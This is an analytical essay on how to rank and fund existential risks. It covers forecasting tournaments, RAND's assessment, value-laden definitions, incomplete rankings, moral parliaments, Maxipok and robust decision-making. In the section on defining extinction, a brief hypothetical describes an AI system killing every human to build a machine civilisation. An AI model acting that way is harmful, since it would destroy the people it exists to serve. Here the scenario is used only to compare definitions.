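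Beard and colleagues scored ten methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and found none best overall. Opinion surveys, the usual method for AI, scored medium for rigour and low for handling of uncertainty. The review recommended more structured methods, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then answer again. At the time, no superforecasters had tried to estimate the chance of human extinction. They did so in the tournament two years later, with much more discussion than in an ordinary survey, and the disagreement remained.

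This review firmly defends putting numbers on risks, although SJ Beard, one of the reviewers, later helped to organise the 2023 pluralism workshop. It argues that people need numbers to prioritise research and to judge measures that reduce one risk while raising another. It also rejects a proposal to have one panel of experts make an overall estimate from the results of every method. The reviewers feared that the panel would blur the differences between methods and introduce its own bias.

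A 2022 United States law required officials to assess global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and the research organisation RAND did the analysis for the government. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It includes deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings, so a disaster that killed relatively few people but brought society to a halt could count as a catastrophe.

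They do not combine these harms into one score, and they explain that the evidence for many of the probabilities is too sparse to make them the main result. Instead, they plot hazards by how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. Asteroids rank high on evidence because astronomers can observe them and past impacts have left traces, while AI and engineered pathogens rank low. Sorting hazards by the quality of the evidence gives something close to the reverse of Ord's list.

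| Source | Outcome | Period | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years from 2020 | AI |
| Tournament | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | To 2100 | AI, for both groups |
| Tournament | More than 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | Nuclear weapons for superforecasters, AI for domain experts |
| Beard and colleagues | Various, from catastrophe to extinction | Various | No ranking |
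| Willis and colleagues | Deaths and three other kinds of harm | 30 years | No ranking |

Some of the RAND numbers describe how often a hazard occurs rather than how often it causes a global disaster. For example, a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, which implies roughly a 0.5% chance by 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from all natural hazards other than disease at 0.05%. They may have thought that most supereruptions would kill less than a tenth of humanity, or assumed a lower frequency. Copying both numbers into one ranking would make volcanoes look ten times as dangerous as the superforecasters thought all these hazards were together.

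The definition of a catastrophe can vary just as much. Willis and colleagues discuss one that counts any event with more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Ten million people is a little over 0.1% of humanity, so this threshold is about eighty times lower than the tournament's. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 passed it, as did several wars and famines, so a ranking based on this definition would presumably place ordinary wars and natural pandemics much higher.

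The RAND assessment recommends planning where the evidence is adequate and research where it isn't. A government can follow this advice without deciding whether AI is worse than nuclear war. Taken too literally, the advice would favour hazards that scientists already understand, a bias that Willis and colleagues warn against. They treat AI largely as something that makes other dangers worse, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

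Other reports differ from Ord's list in which risks they cover and how they define them. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers topics including climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. It discusses AI in the context of military decisions, which is a much narrower subject than Ord's unaligned AI. If such a report gives AI less prominence than Ord does, that is only weak evidence against his ranking, because the two are assessing different dangers.

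### How independent is the agreement?

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader of the institute's announcement quoted. Many of the experts had probably heard the same arguments for ranking AI first, and perhaps seen Ord's estimates too. Their agreement with Ord is therefore weaker evidence than if they had formed their views independently.

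The superforecasters' agreement that AI is the largest extinction risk is more informative, because they had fewer ties to the movement and thought the experts' probabilities were much too high. They probably didn't adopt the experts' ranking of AI during the tournament, since the discussions changed so few minds. But the superforecasters are not fully independent of one another. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group, and that their higher reciprocal scores came from predicting each other's views.

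How the institute recruited experts for the tournament may also have affected which risk ranked second. It advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and approached organisations that work on existential risk. In a reply to a reader of Williams, the team said it expected its biorisk experts to be more worried than people at an ordinary health-security conference. The seven biorisk experts who finished supplied the 1% estimate that puts engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons, so a different seven might well have reversed the order.

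The wording of a question can also create agreement or disagreement. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of percentages. One of its employees thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. If the wording lowered every estimate by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. But if people already had firm numbers in mind for AI and not for pathogens, a change of wording could shift only their pathogen estimates, which could change the ranking.

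Researchers could look for specialists with no connection to the field, but these specialists may be reluctant to consider extreme scenarios or speak publicly about them. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. Many were inclined to reject the idea. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic, asked why a disease could not be, and had them imagine such a disease. All but one then accepted that it was possible, and they reached a reasonable degree of consensus. They still refused to let Manheim quote them because they feared for their reputations. Their estimates drew on outside knowledge, but they gave them only after an existential risk researcher had talked them through the scenario.

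## Can risks be ranked when people value different things?

People who agreed on every probability could still rank the risks differently. Someone who thinks the worst thing about extinction is the loss of all future generations will care mostly about the chance that everybody dies. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today will also worry a great deal about a war that kills a billion of them, even if the survivors rebuild.

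These two people disagree about values, but neither has trouble ranking risks. Each might know exactly how much worse extinction is than a lesser disaster. Each could give a donor a complete list, but the donor would have a problem because the lists differ.

If some values have no common measure, as some philosophers hold, even one person can have difficulty ranking things. Someone might care about both human lives and the survival of cultures, and think there is no rate of exchange between them. Even this person can often rank things. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) calls things incommensurable when no common unit measures them, and points out that one can still be better than another. No unit measures how much an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more. Ranking fails only when neither option seems at least as good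 as the other overall.

### Values inside the definitions

Cremer and Kemp argue that the definition of an existential risk already contains values, so values affect the ranking before anyone estimates a probability. Bostrom's definition refers to "desirable future development", Ord's to humanity's long-term potential, and a third to expected value. Under all three, the tragedy is the loss of a valuable future rather than the suffering and death of the people alive at the time.

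Ord leaves "potential" undefined on purpose. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential before deciding what that potential is. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's definition in one respect. It openly favours advanced technology, so readers can see the value judgement and reject it.

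They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, including extinction. Their objection therefore matters little for asteroids but more for AI, since an AI catastrophe might leave humans alive but powerless, and people will disagree about how bad that would be.

Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the study of existential risk into four parts. Two would be mainly scientific, covering what makes global catastrophes likely and what makes extinction likely. The other two would be mainly philosophical, covering whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are worth hoping for. They admit that the parts would overlap, because deciding whether a preventive measure is worth its dangers requires some view of a good society.

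Even "extinction" is hard to define without making a value judgement. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, settles on the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, because she thinks that, from an impartial point of view, it would be no catastrophe if an equally intelligent and sentient successor replaced our species. Cremer and Kemp want to study the future of *Homo sapiens*. Suppose an AI system killed every human and then built a flourishing civilisation of sentient machines. Cremer and Kemp would count this as extinction and Greaves would not, so the choice of definition could greatly change the estimate of extinction risk from AI.

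Greaves also explains why people disagree about how bad extinction would be. If the value of the future is the sum of everyone's well-being, extinction would be an enormous loss. Views that judge outcomes by their effects on particular people, or that put preventing suffering far ahead of creating happiness, may not imply this. Some philosophers think early extinction would be good overall, because humans do so much harm to other animals.

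A scientist can estimate the chance of extinction without settling what people should value. But a funder using the estimate must still decide how much extinction matters compared with other disasters. Separating the science from the ethics moves that value judgement to a later stage, where other people can see it and replace it with their own. I think this is an improvement, though it doesn't produce a ranking by itself.

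### How much of the ranking survives

Here are some invented figures for four hazards. The right-hand column includes the disasters that kill everyone.

| Hazard | Chance of extinction | Chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 5% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 8% |
| Asteroid | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A group that can't agree on how much worse extinction is than mass death can still rank one risk above another when the first is more likely to cause each of them. By this test, AI ranks above the pandemic, and AI, the pandemic, and nuclear war all rank above the asteroid. That settles four of the six pairs. The group still can't rank nuclear war against AI or the pandemic, because nuclear war is the least likely of the three to cause extinction but the most likely to cause mass death.

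The group can rank more pairs of risks if its members agree even roughly on how much worse extinction is than a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. They can score the lesser disaster as 1, multiply each outcome's score by its probability in per cent, and add the results. Nuclear war has a 7.5% chance of causing the lesser disaster and a 0.5% chance of causing extinction. If extinction is ten times as bad, nuclear war's total is 7.5 + (0.5 × 10), or 12.5.

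| If extinction is: | AI | Pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 8 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 10 times as bad | 32 | 12 | 12.5 |
| 100 times as bad | 302 | 102 | 57.5 |

AI ranks first if extinction is more than 2.2 times as bad as the lesser disaster, and the pandemic overtakes nuclear war when extinction is 11 times as bad. Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive at the time would use a multiple of 10, since extinction kills ten times as many, and would still put AI first. A longtermist would use a far larger multiple, but the two would disagree only about second place.

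Estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament show a similar pattern. The domain experts put AI first on both measures, so it ranks first however much worse extinction is. With the superforecasters' medians, AI ranks first only if extinction is more than about seven times as bad. The superforecasters also put engineered pathogens below nuclear weapons on both measures, so they would not move into second place however much worse extinction is.

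Requiring agreement on every measure becomes a problem as people add more measures, because a new one can prevent the group from ranking a pair of risks but can never help it rank a pair it couldn't rank before. If the group also cared about the survival of small, isolated peoples, for example, it might think a pandemic threatens them more than AI does. It could then no longer rank AI above the pandemic, which would leave three ranked pairs.

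Views that welcome extinction are the greatest obstacle to a shared ranking. Someone who thinks early extinction would be good would reverse the order of the first column. If the group ranked one risk above another only when everyone, including this person, agreed, it could not rank any pair. Researchers who want a ranking must either exclude some moral views or give them limited weight instead of a veto.

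### Choosing from an incomplete ranking

An incomplete ranking may be enough to make a choice. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. In the four-hazard table, no risk is optimal, but AI and nuclear war are both maximal. If the group wanted to start with the worst risk, it could reasonably start with either, but not with the pandemic or the asteroid.

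In Sen's example, a man called Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after thinking as hard as possible, Ashraf may be unable to say that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse. Sen doesn't see this as a failure of reasoning. Ashraf can still be sure that losing Nineveh is less bad than losing the whole of Syria, and he can reasonably choose to prevent either attack.

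Some gaps in a ranking are temporary. If new research on nuclear winter raised the estimated chance of extinction from nuclear war above 3%, nuclear war would be worse than AI on both measures. Sen calls such a gap "tentative", and uses "assertive" for one that remains after the reasoning is finished. Ashraf's gap may be assertive. A funder facing a tentative gap can't always wait for more research. Sen recalls the donkey that starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, though either would have kept it alive.

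A group whose members each have a complete ranking can build a partial one by keeping only the comparisons they all share. Sen calls this the "intersection" of their rankings, as quoted in a review in La Vie des idées. The reviewer asks why people who can't agree on principles of justice should agree that ridding the world of famine comes first. Nothing guarantees that they will, but people can share a comparison without sharing a principle. Two people with very different ideas about extinction can both see that the asteroid in the table is the smallest risk. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, recommend partial rankings for problems such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

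A person who can't rank AI against nuclear war needn't think them equally bad. Ruth Chang shows why with a "small improvement argument". Suppose you can't say whether a lemon sorbet or a slice of apple pie tastes better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie. If the two had been exactly equal, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet, but you may still be unable to choose. Similarly, suppose the chance of nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity fell from 8% to 7.9%. Nuclear war would then be slightly less bad, but someone who was torn between it and AI would probably still be torn.

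Philosophers disagree about what this proves. Ruth Chang concludes that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two rival explanations. One is that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with borderline cases. The other is that one option is better but we don't know enough to tell which.

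Of the three explanations, ignorance matters most to a donor, because it implies that more research or reflection could help. Whichever explanation is right, a tiny change in an estimate is unlikely to settle a hard comparison.

Incomplete rankings can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a donor is funding a good AI project and can't rank it against a nuclear project. The donor switches to the nuclear project, and later switches again to an AI project that is slightly worse than the original. Each switch looked permissible, but together they left the donor funding a worse project than the one they started with. A donor can avoid this by remembering which options they have already turned down.

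### Two ways to get a full order

A person who isn't sure which moral view is right can give each view a probability, called a credence. Under the method called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, the person multiplies each view's score for an option by the credence in that view, then adds up the results. This works like an ordinary expected value calculation, except that the uncertainty is about ethics. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) covers the method at book length.

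The usual objection is that a view on which the stakes are vast will outweigh all the others. Cremer and Kemp complain that total utilitarianism tends to dominate such calculations once someone assumes a large future population. The invented figures show how easily this happens.

A person might be almost certain that only deaths among people alive at the time matter. On that view, nuclear war is slightly worse than the pandemic, scoring 12.5 to the pandemic's 12. But suppose the person also gives a one-in-a-million credence to the view that future lives count equally. Cremer and Kemp cite a low-end estimate that 10 million billion people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. On this second view, losing them all would be about 12 million times as bad as killing a tenth of today's population.

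At a credence of one in a million, the future-focused view adds about 12 to the pandemic's score and 6 to nuclear war's, so the pandemic now leads by 24 to 18.5. Any credence above about 1 in 12 million would reverse the order.

This calculation assumes that a death counts for the same amount on both views. If we instead scale the views so that extinction is equally bad on each, the future-focused view needs a credence of about 1 in 11 to put the pandemic ahead. The choice of scale therefore matters far more here than any plausible change in the hazards' probabilities. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists five ways of putting moral theories on a common scale and notes that philosophers disagree about which is correct and whether such comparisons mean anything.

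Someone could accept the swamping and say that high stakes ought to count for more, since people do take small chances of terrible outcomes seriously. But *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a person who takes seriously a theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times as valuable as ordinary ones should probably also give some credence to theories on which they are a hundred thousand times as valuable, ten billion times as valuable, and so on. If the credences fall more slowly than the stakes rise, each theory outweighs the one before it and the expected value has no limit.

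A moral parliament is supposed to prevent moral views that assign enormous stakes to an outcome from dominating the decision. Bostrom (2009) proposed the idea while working with Ord. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, regardless of how high the stakes are under that view, and the delegates bargain and vote.

Imagine 100 delegates using the same table of hazards. Forty think extinction is twice as bad as the lesser disaster, 35 think it is ten times as bad, and 25 think it is a hundred times as bad. The delegates rank AI above nuclear war by 60 votes to 40, and nuclear war above the pandemic by 75 to 25. This gives a complete ranking, with AI first, nuclear war second and the pandemic third. The ranking would be the same if the last 25 delegates thought extinction was 12 million times as bad.

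In a parliament of 100 delegates, simple majority voting would let 51 ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If 60% of delegates voted to rank AI first and 40% voted for nuclear war, without bargaining, those would also be each risk's chances of coming first. Neither side can be sure of winning, so both have a reason to make a deal, such as dividing the money between the two risks.

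The parliament gives a less definite answer than the calculation. A funder can act now on a lottery or a deal, but neither ranks the risks. If the delegates cared about more than these two measures, majority votes could also form a cycle, with AI beating nuclear war, nuclear war beating the pandemic and the pandemic beating AI. Bostrom called the model "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was under-determined. It also has to start from somebody's credences, and people will disagree about whose to use when a whole field adopts it.

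### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom's Maxipok rule avoids most of these difficulties by ranking actions on a single measure. Under the rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Disasters that humanity would recover from count only if they make an existential catastrophe more likely, and differences between surviving civilisations do not count.

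In *Beyond Existential Risk* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the second omission is a serious mistake. They are longtermists who rank actions by expected value, so they would still use a single scale, but they think the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is the wrong one.

They compare an action with a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript x stands for the action and b for the baseline. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action raises expected value by PₓKₓ − P_bK_b, which splits into two parts:

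gain in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

An action's existential impact comes from making catastrophe less likely, while its trajectory impact comes from making a surviving civilisation better or worse. Maxipok is based only on existential impact.

In their main example, terrorists can make weapons that would kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that this will happen. A strong world government would cut the risk to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts.

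Without the world government, the expected value is 99% of 1, or 0.99. With it, survival is certain but the future is worth only 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice. It would have the higher expected value only if the original extinction risk were above 5%, or the damage to the future below 1%.

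The same arithmetic can add new items to a list of risks. A 20% chance of permanently losing 5% of the future's value reduces its expected value as much as a 1% chance of extinction, the pandemic's figure in the four-hazard table. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the argument, suggests working on any "grand challenge" that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Its candidates include the rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing resources in space.

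Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because no action could then have much trajectory impact. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually work out what is good and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

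Another argument is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. A happy society of a hundred billion people does seem nearly as good as things can get. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness has no matching limit, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Futures could therefore range from good to extremely bad, rather than cluster at two points.

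The argument they take most seriously is that the best uses of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so any future that misses them is nearly worthless. They take no position on whether the best uses are that much better, but they doubt that this would save Dichotomy. Different groups might control different parts of space, and if a third of them used their resources in the best way, the future would have about a third of its possible value. A commenter on the forum version noted that with a vast number of groups, the differences would average out and most futures would be about equally good. Dichotomy would then hold after all, so this reply depends on the number of groups being fairly small.

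Trajectory impacts also have to last. Most political changes fade, and if all of them did, only extinction would affect the far future. MacAskill and Assadi think some arrangements are reasonably likely to become permanent this century, and that this is at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. Their judgement, much like estimates of AI risk, depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

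Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought MacAskill and Assadi had criticized an unusually strong version of the rule. Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. One bad recommendation can't refute a rule of thumb, and Cotton-Barratt wanted to know how often Maxipok leads to good decisions compared with other simple rules. He also found a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible, in which most permanent changes for the worse would destroy over 90% of the future's value. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, which people following Maxipok would already try to prevent.

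The world-government case falls outside that category because a 5% loss isn't "drastic". But Cremer and Kemp asked how large a loss must be to count as existential, and Bostrom's definition gives no number. If 5% were enough, forming the world government would itself be an existential catastrophe and Maxipok would forbid it.

The 5% figure also depends on a moral view. Someone who values order more than diversity might think the world government would improve the future. Another forum commenter argued that this kind of disagreement makes Maxipok easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent.

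## How should money and researchers be divided when the ranking is uncertain?

A donor who is unsure which risk is largest can still give some risks more than others. Someone who thinks AI is probably a much larger risk than nuclear war, but might be wrong, can give AI most of the budget and nuclear war a little. The right shares depend partly on how large the risks seem and partly on how quickly extra money stops being useful.

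### Diminishing returns

If every dollar did as much good as the one before, a donor should give everything to the best option, however small its lead. In most fields, though, the first grants go to the strongest people and projects, and later grants to weaker ones. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), guessed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that for causes such as AI risk, once a funder was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good.

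That guess is now ten years old, and the AI field has grown. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by early 2025 technical AI safety was held back more by a shortage of money and talent than by a lack of useful research directions. The field can therefore probably absorb more money now before returns fall.

A common model of diminishing returns is logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the money does the same amount of good. Cotton-Barratt explains why a research field might behave like this. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and the harder ones are no more valuable. If researchers start with the easiest, the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves ten more, and the last ten take another $1 billion.

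The logarithmic pattern does not hold if one discovery matters far more than the rest, and it often does not hold at the beginning or end of a field. Returns also fall more slowly if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In Cotton-Barratt's model of a field working on 100 problems at once, doubling total spending from 1,000 units to 2,000 reduced the value of the next unit by about 30%, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it.

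### Dividing $100 million

With logarithmic returns, the good that one more dollar does is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already spent on it. A donor should keep moving money to wherever the next dollar does most good, until this ratio is the same for every risk. Each risk's share of the budget then equals its share of the total weight:

amount for a risk = budget × (weight of that risk ÷ sum of all the weights)

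The table shows three ways to divide $100 million. The first uses Ord's estimates as weights, the second treats the four risks as equally large, and the third allocates half the budget according to each view, as two delegations in a moral parliament might agree to do.

| Risk | Ord's estimate | Ord's weights | Equal weights | Half to each view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | $73.9m | $25m | $49.4m |
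| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | $24.6m | $25m | $24.8m |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | $0.7m | $25m | $12.9m |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | $0.7m | $25m | $12.9m |

If the donor divides half the money according to a view that gives AI no special priority, about 49% of the budget still goes to AI. Nuclear war and climate change each get about 17 times as much as under Ord's weights, and pandemics get almost the same amount under all three splits.

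The compromise has a cost whichever view is right. One way to measure it is to ask how much smaller a perfectly divided budget could be and still do as much good. If Ord's weights are right, the compromise is worth this fraction of the full budget:

(49.4 ÷ 73.9)^0.739 × (24.8 ÷ 24.6)^0.246 × (12.9 ÷ 0.74)^0.015 ≈ 0.78

Each bracket compares a risk's actual share of the money with its ideal share, and the exponent is the ideal share. The last term combines nuclear war and climate change. The compromise therefore wastes the equivalent of 22% of the money. The same calculation gives the other losses.

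| Split | Loss if Ord's weights are right | Loss if equal weights are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's weights | 0% | 78% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 0% |
| Half to each view | 22% | 15% |

The 78% is less certain than it looks because it depends on returns being logarithmic even when a risk gets only $0.7 million. Cotton-Barratt trusts the model least for fields that small.

How quickly returns diminish also affects the split. If Karnofsky's guess holds at every level of spending, ten times the money always does twice the good. Returns would then fall more slowly than under the logarithmic model, and Ord's weights would give AI about 83% of the budget, pandemics 17%, and nuclear war and climate change about 0.1% each.

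### What the example leaves out

The weights measure only the size of each risk. If the same percentage increase in spending would solve ten times as large a share of the nuclear problem as of any other, the donor should multiply the nuclear weight by ten. Under Ord's weights, nuclear war's share would then rise from 0.7% to about 7%, and AI's would fall from 74% to 69%.

The example also treats the risks as separate. A donor who paid for food stockpiles out of the nuclear budget alone would undervalue them, because they help with other risks too.

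Existing spending probably matters most, because the ideal shares apply to everyone's money combined. Suppose other funders already spend $80 million on AI, $18 million on engineered pandemics, and $1 million each on nuclear war and climate change. On Ord's weights, the next dollar would do about one and a half times as much good for pandemics as for AI. A new donor should give about the first $8.7 million entirely to pandemics, even though Ord rates the risk from AI three times as high.

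Small donors usually have little reason to diversify, because a gift of $1,000 is too small to change which risk has the largest gap. Splitting it only moves money from the best option to the second best. Karnofsky did not recommend diversification for someone giving $100 a year, or even $100,000. A thousand small donors can still fund work on a range of risks between them if they disagree about which has the largest gap.

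Small donors can also overshoot if they all agree on which risk to fund. If 20,000 people each gave $1,000 to pandemics in the same year, they would give $20 million, over twice the amount needed to fill the gap. Small donors therefore need to know roughly what everyone else is doing, or give through a fund whose managers know.

### Dividing people

Money is easier to divide than researchers. Dividing 20 researchers by Ord's weights would put about 15 on AI, five on pandemics, and 0.15 each on nuclear war and climate change. In practice, the last two would get one full-time person each or nobody.

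Giving each lower-ranked risk one researcher loses fairly little. If 13 of twenty researchers worked on AI, five on pandemics and one on each of the other two risks, the loss under Ord's weights and logarithmic returns would be about the same as losing slightly more than one researcher. Karnofsky found that Open Philanthropy similarly gained a great deal from having one full-time person on a cause, with a few colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, while extra staff generally seemed likely to add much less.

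The calculation treats researchers as interchangeable. Someone who has spent fifteen years on arms control would probably need a long time to become as useful in AI safety, so a field whose researchers already have varied expertise should stay more varied than its ranking of risks alone would suggest. New students have fewer skills to lose by moving, so the case for sending them to the largest gap is stronger.

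### Choosing without trusted probabilities

Dividing a budget in proportion to weights requires someone to supply the weights, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can do this well for existential risks. They regard expected value as a useful theoretical tool but think it is hardest to apply when probabilities are low and very uncertain. They also think numbers can make personal intuitions look objective. *How to think about an uncertain future*, a post from within effective altruism, similarly argues that expected value works well for comparing health charities with good evidence behind them but is often the wrong tool for decisions about the distant future.

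The philosopher John Broome takes the opposite view, that people should make their best guesses at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe the worry that the policy which looks best on one guess might be disastrous on others that the evidence doesn't rule out.

Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000, is a way to look for policies without this weakness. Analysts generate many possible futures by computer, test each policy in all of them, and identify the conditions that make it fail. Finally, they look for further futures in which the recommended policy would do badly. In one study, Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination did better than the tax alone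 when severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely.

Analysts usually score a policy by its regret, which is the difference between what it achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. One rule, minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that this rule is appealing because a policy's largest regret is the most it could fall short of the best choice in any of the listed futures.

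Suppose a donor is unsure whether most existential risk comes from AI (the AI view) or from several disasters combining (the cascade view). The donor can fund AI work, general resilience or a mix of the two. The invented scores below show how much good each option would do if each view were right. The mix scores better than the average of the other two because the first dollars spent on anything usually do the most good.

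| Option | AI view is right | Cascade view is right | Expected value at 70% on the AI view | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 10 | 1 | 7.3 | 3 |
| General resilience | 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 8 |
| Mix | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 2 |

A donor who is 70% confident in the AI view and maximises expected value should fund AI work. Under minimax regret, the same donor should fund the mix, because it could fall short of the best option by at most 2, while AI work could fall short by 3. Hedging with the mix lowers expected value by 0.8.

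Whether the mix is worth the loss of 0.8 depends on how much the donor trusts their 70% confidence in the AI view. The mix has the highest expected value when that confidence is between about 14% and 50%. A donor who arrived at 70% after years of careful work has little reason to hedge, but one who might have said 45% on another day has a much better reason.

Minimax regret is less cautious than maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. If general resilience scored 3.1 instead of 2 on the AI view, its worst outcome would be better than the mix's worst outcome of 3. Under maximin, the donor would then choose general resilience, giving up 4.9 on the AI view to gain 0.1 in the worst case. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, also describes maximin as often too conservative.

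Climate researchers use minimax regret on real problems. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 different model structures and finds that robustness across them favours faster emissions cuts. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model but does not assign probabilities to the models themselves. A donor could treat the AI and cascade views the same way, averaging where there is decent evidence and hedging where there isn't, although existential risk researchers would have a harder time finding 100 published models to compare.

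### Options that change the answer

An option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the donor could also fund a riskier AI project that would score 13 on the AI view and nothing on the cascade view. The mix could then fall short by as much as 5, if the AI view is right, compared with at most 4 for the new project and 3 for AI work. Under minimax regret, the donor should therefore switch from the mix to AI work, even though the only change is the addition of a project they won't fund.

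This is a serious problem when people disagree about what to put on the list. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer to check whether each option meets a fixed threshold. If the donor wants a score of at least 3, the mix meets it on both views and the other options meet it on only one, whether or not the risky project is available. This rule is a form of robust satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough across a wide range of possibilities.

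They also think a fixed threshold suits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be zero on this measure, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

The donor still has to choose the threshold, and the answer can depend on it. With a threshold of 4, each of the three original options passes under only one view.

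Another approach is to choose the option that is best in the most futures. Mogensen and Thorstad reject this because similar options can split the vote. If resilience is best in 60 futures out of 100 and AI work in 40, resilience wins. But if a donor lists two versions of resilience and each is best in 30, AI work wins. Counting the futures in which an option is good enough largely avoids this problem, because both versions can be good enough in the same future.

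Mogensen and Thorstad mainly worry that robustness may bring probabilities back in without anyone admitting it. To say that a policy does well in most futures, analysts have to count futures, and counting them equally looks very much like giving them equal probabilities. If 90 of the 100 futures on a list are variations on a food crisis, resilience will look robust because of how the analysts wrote the list. They offer a possible reply for people who compare sets of probabilities instead of futures, but aren't sure it works. They also point out that nobody has been able to test robust satisficing on decisions whose effects take many decades to appear.

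### Which possibilities deserve a share?

Hedging can put money into weak projects. Minimax regret partly protects against this, because an option that achieves little on any view causes little regret when the donor passes it over. If resilience scored only 1.5 on the cascade view and the mix scored 1.2, AI work would have the smallest maximum regret. A fixed quota has no such protection, so a funder who has promised 13% of the budget to nuclear work may end up supporting weak applicants just to spend the money.

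Far-fetched possibilities are harder to handle. Minimax regret gives every view on the list full weight, however unlikely. Expected value gives unlikely views less weight, but vast stakes can offset this. Cremer and Kemp illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

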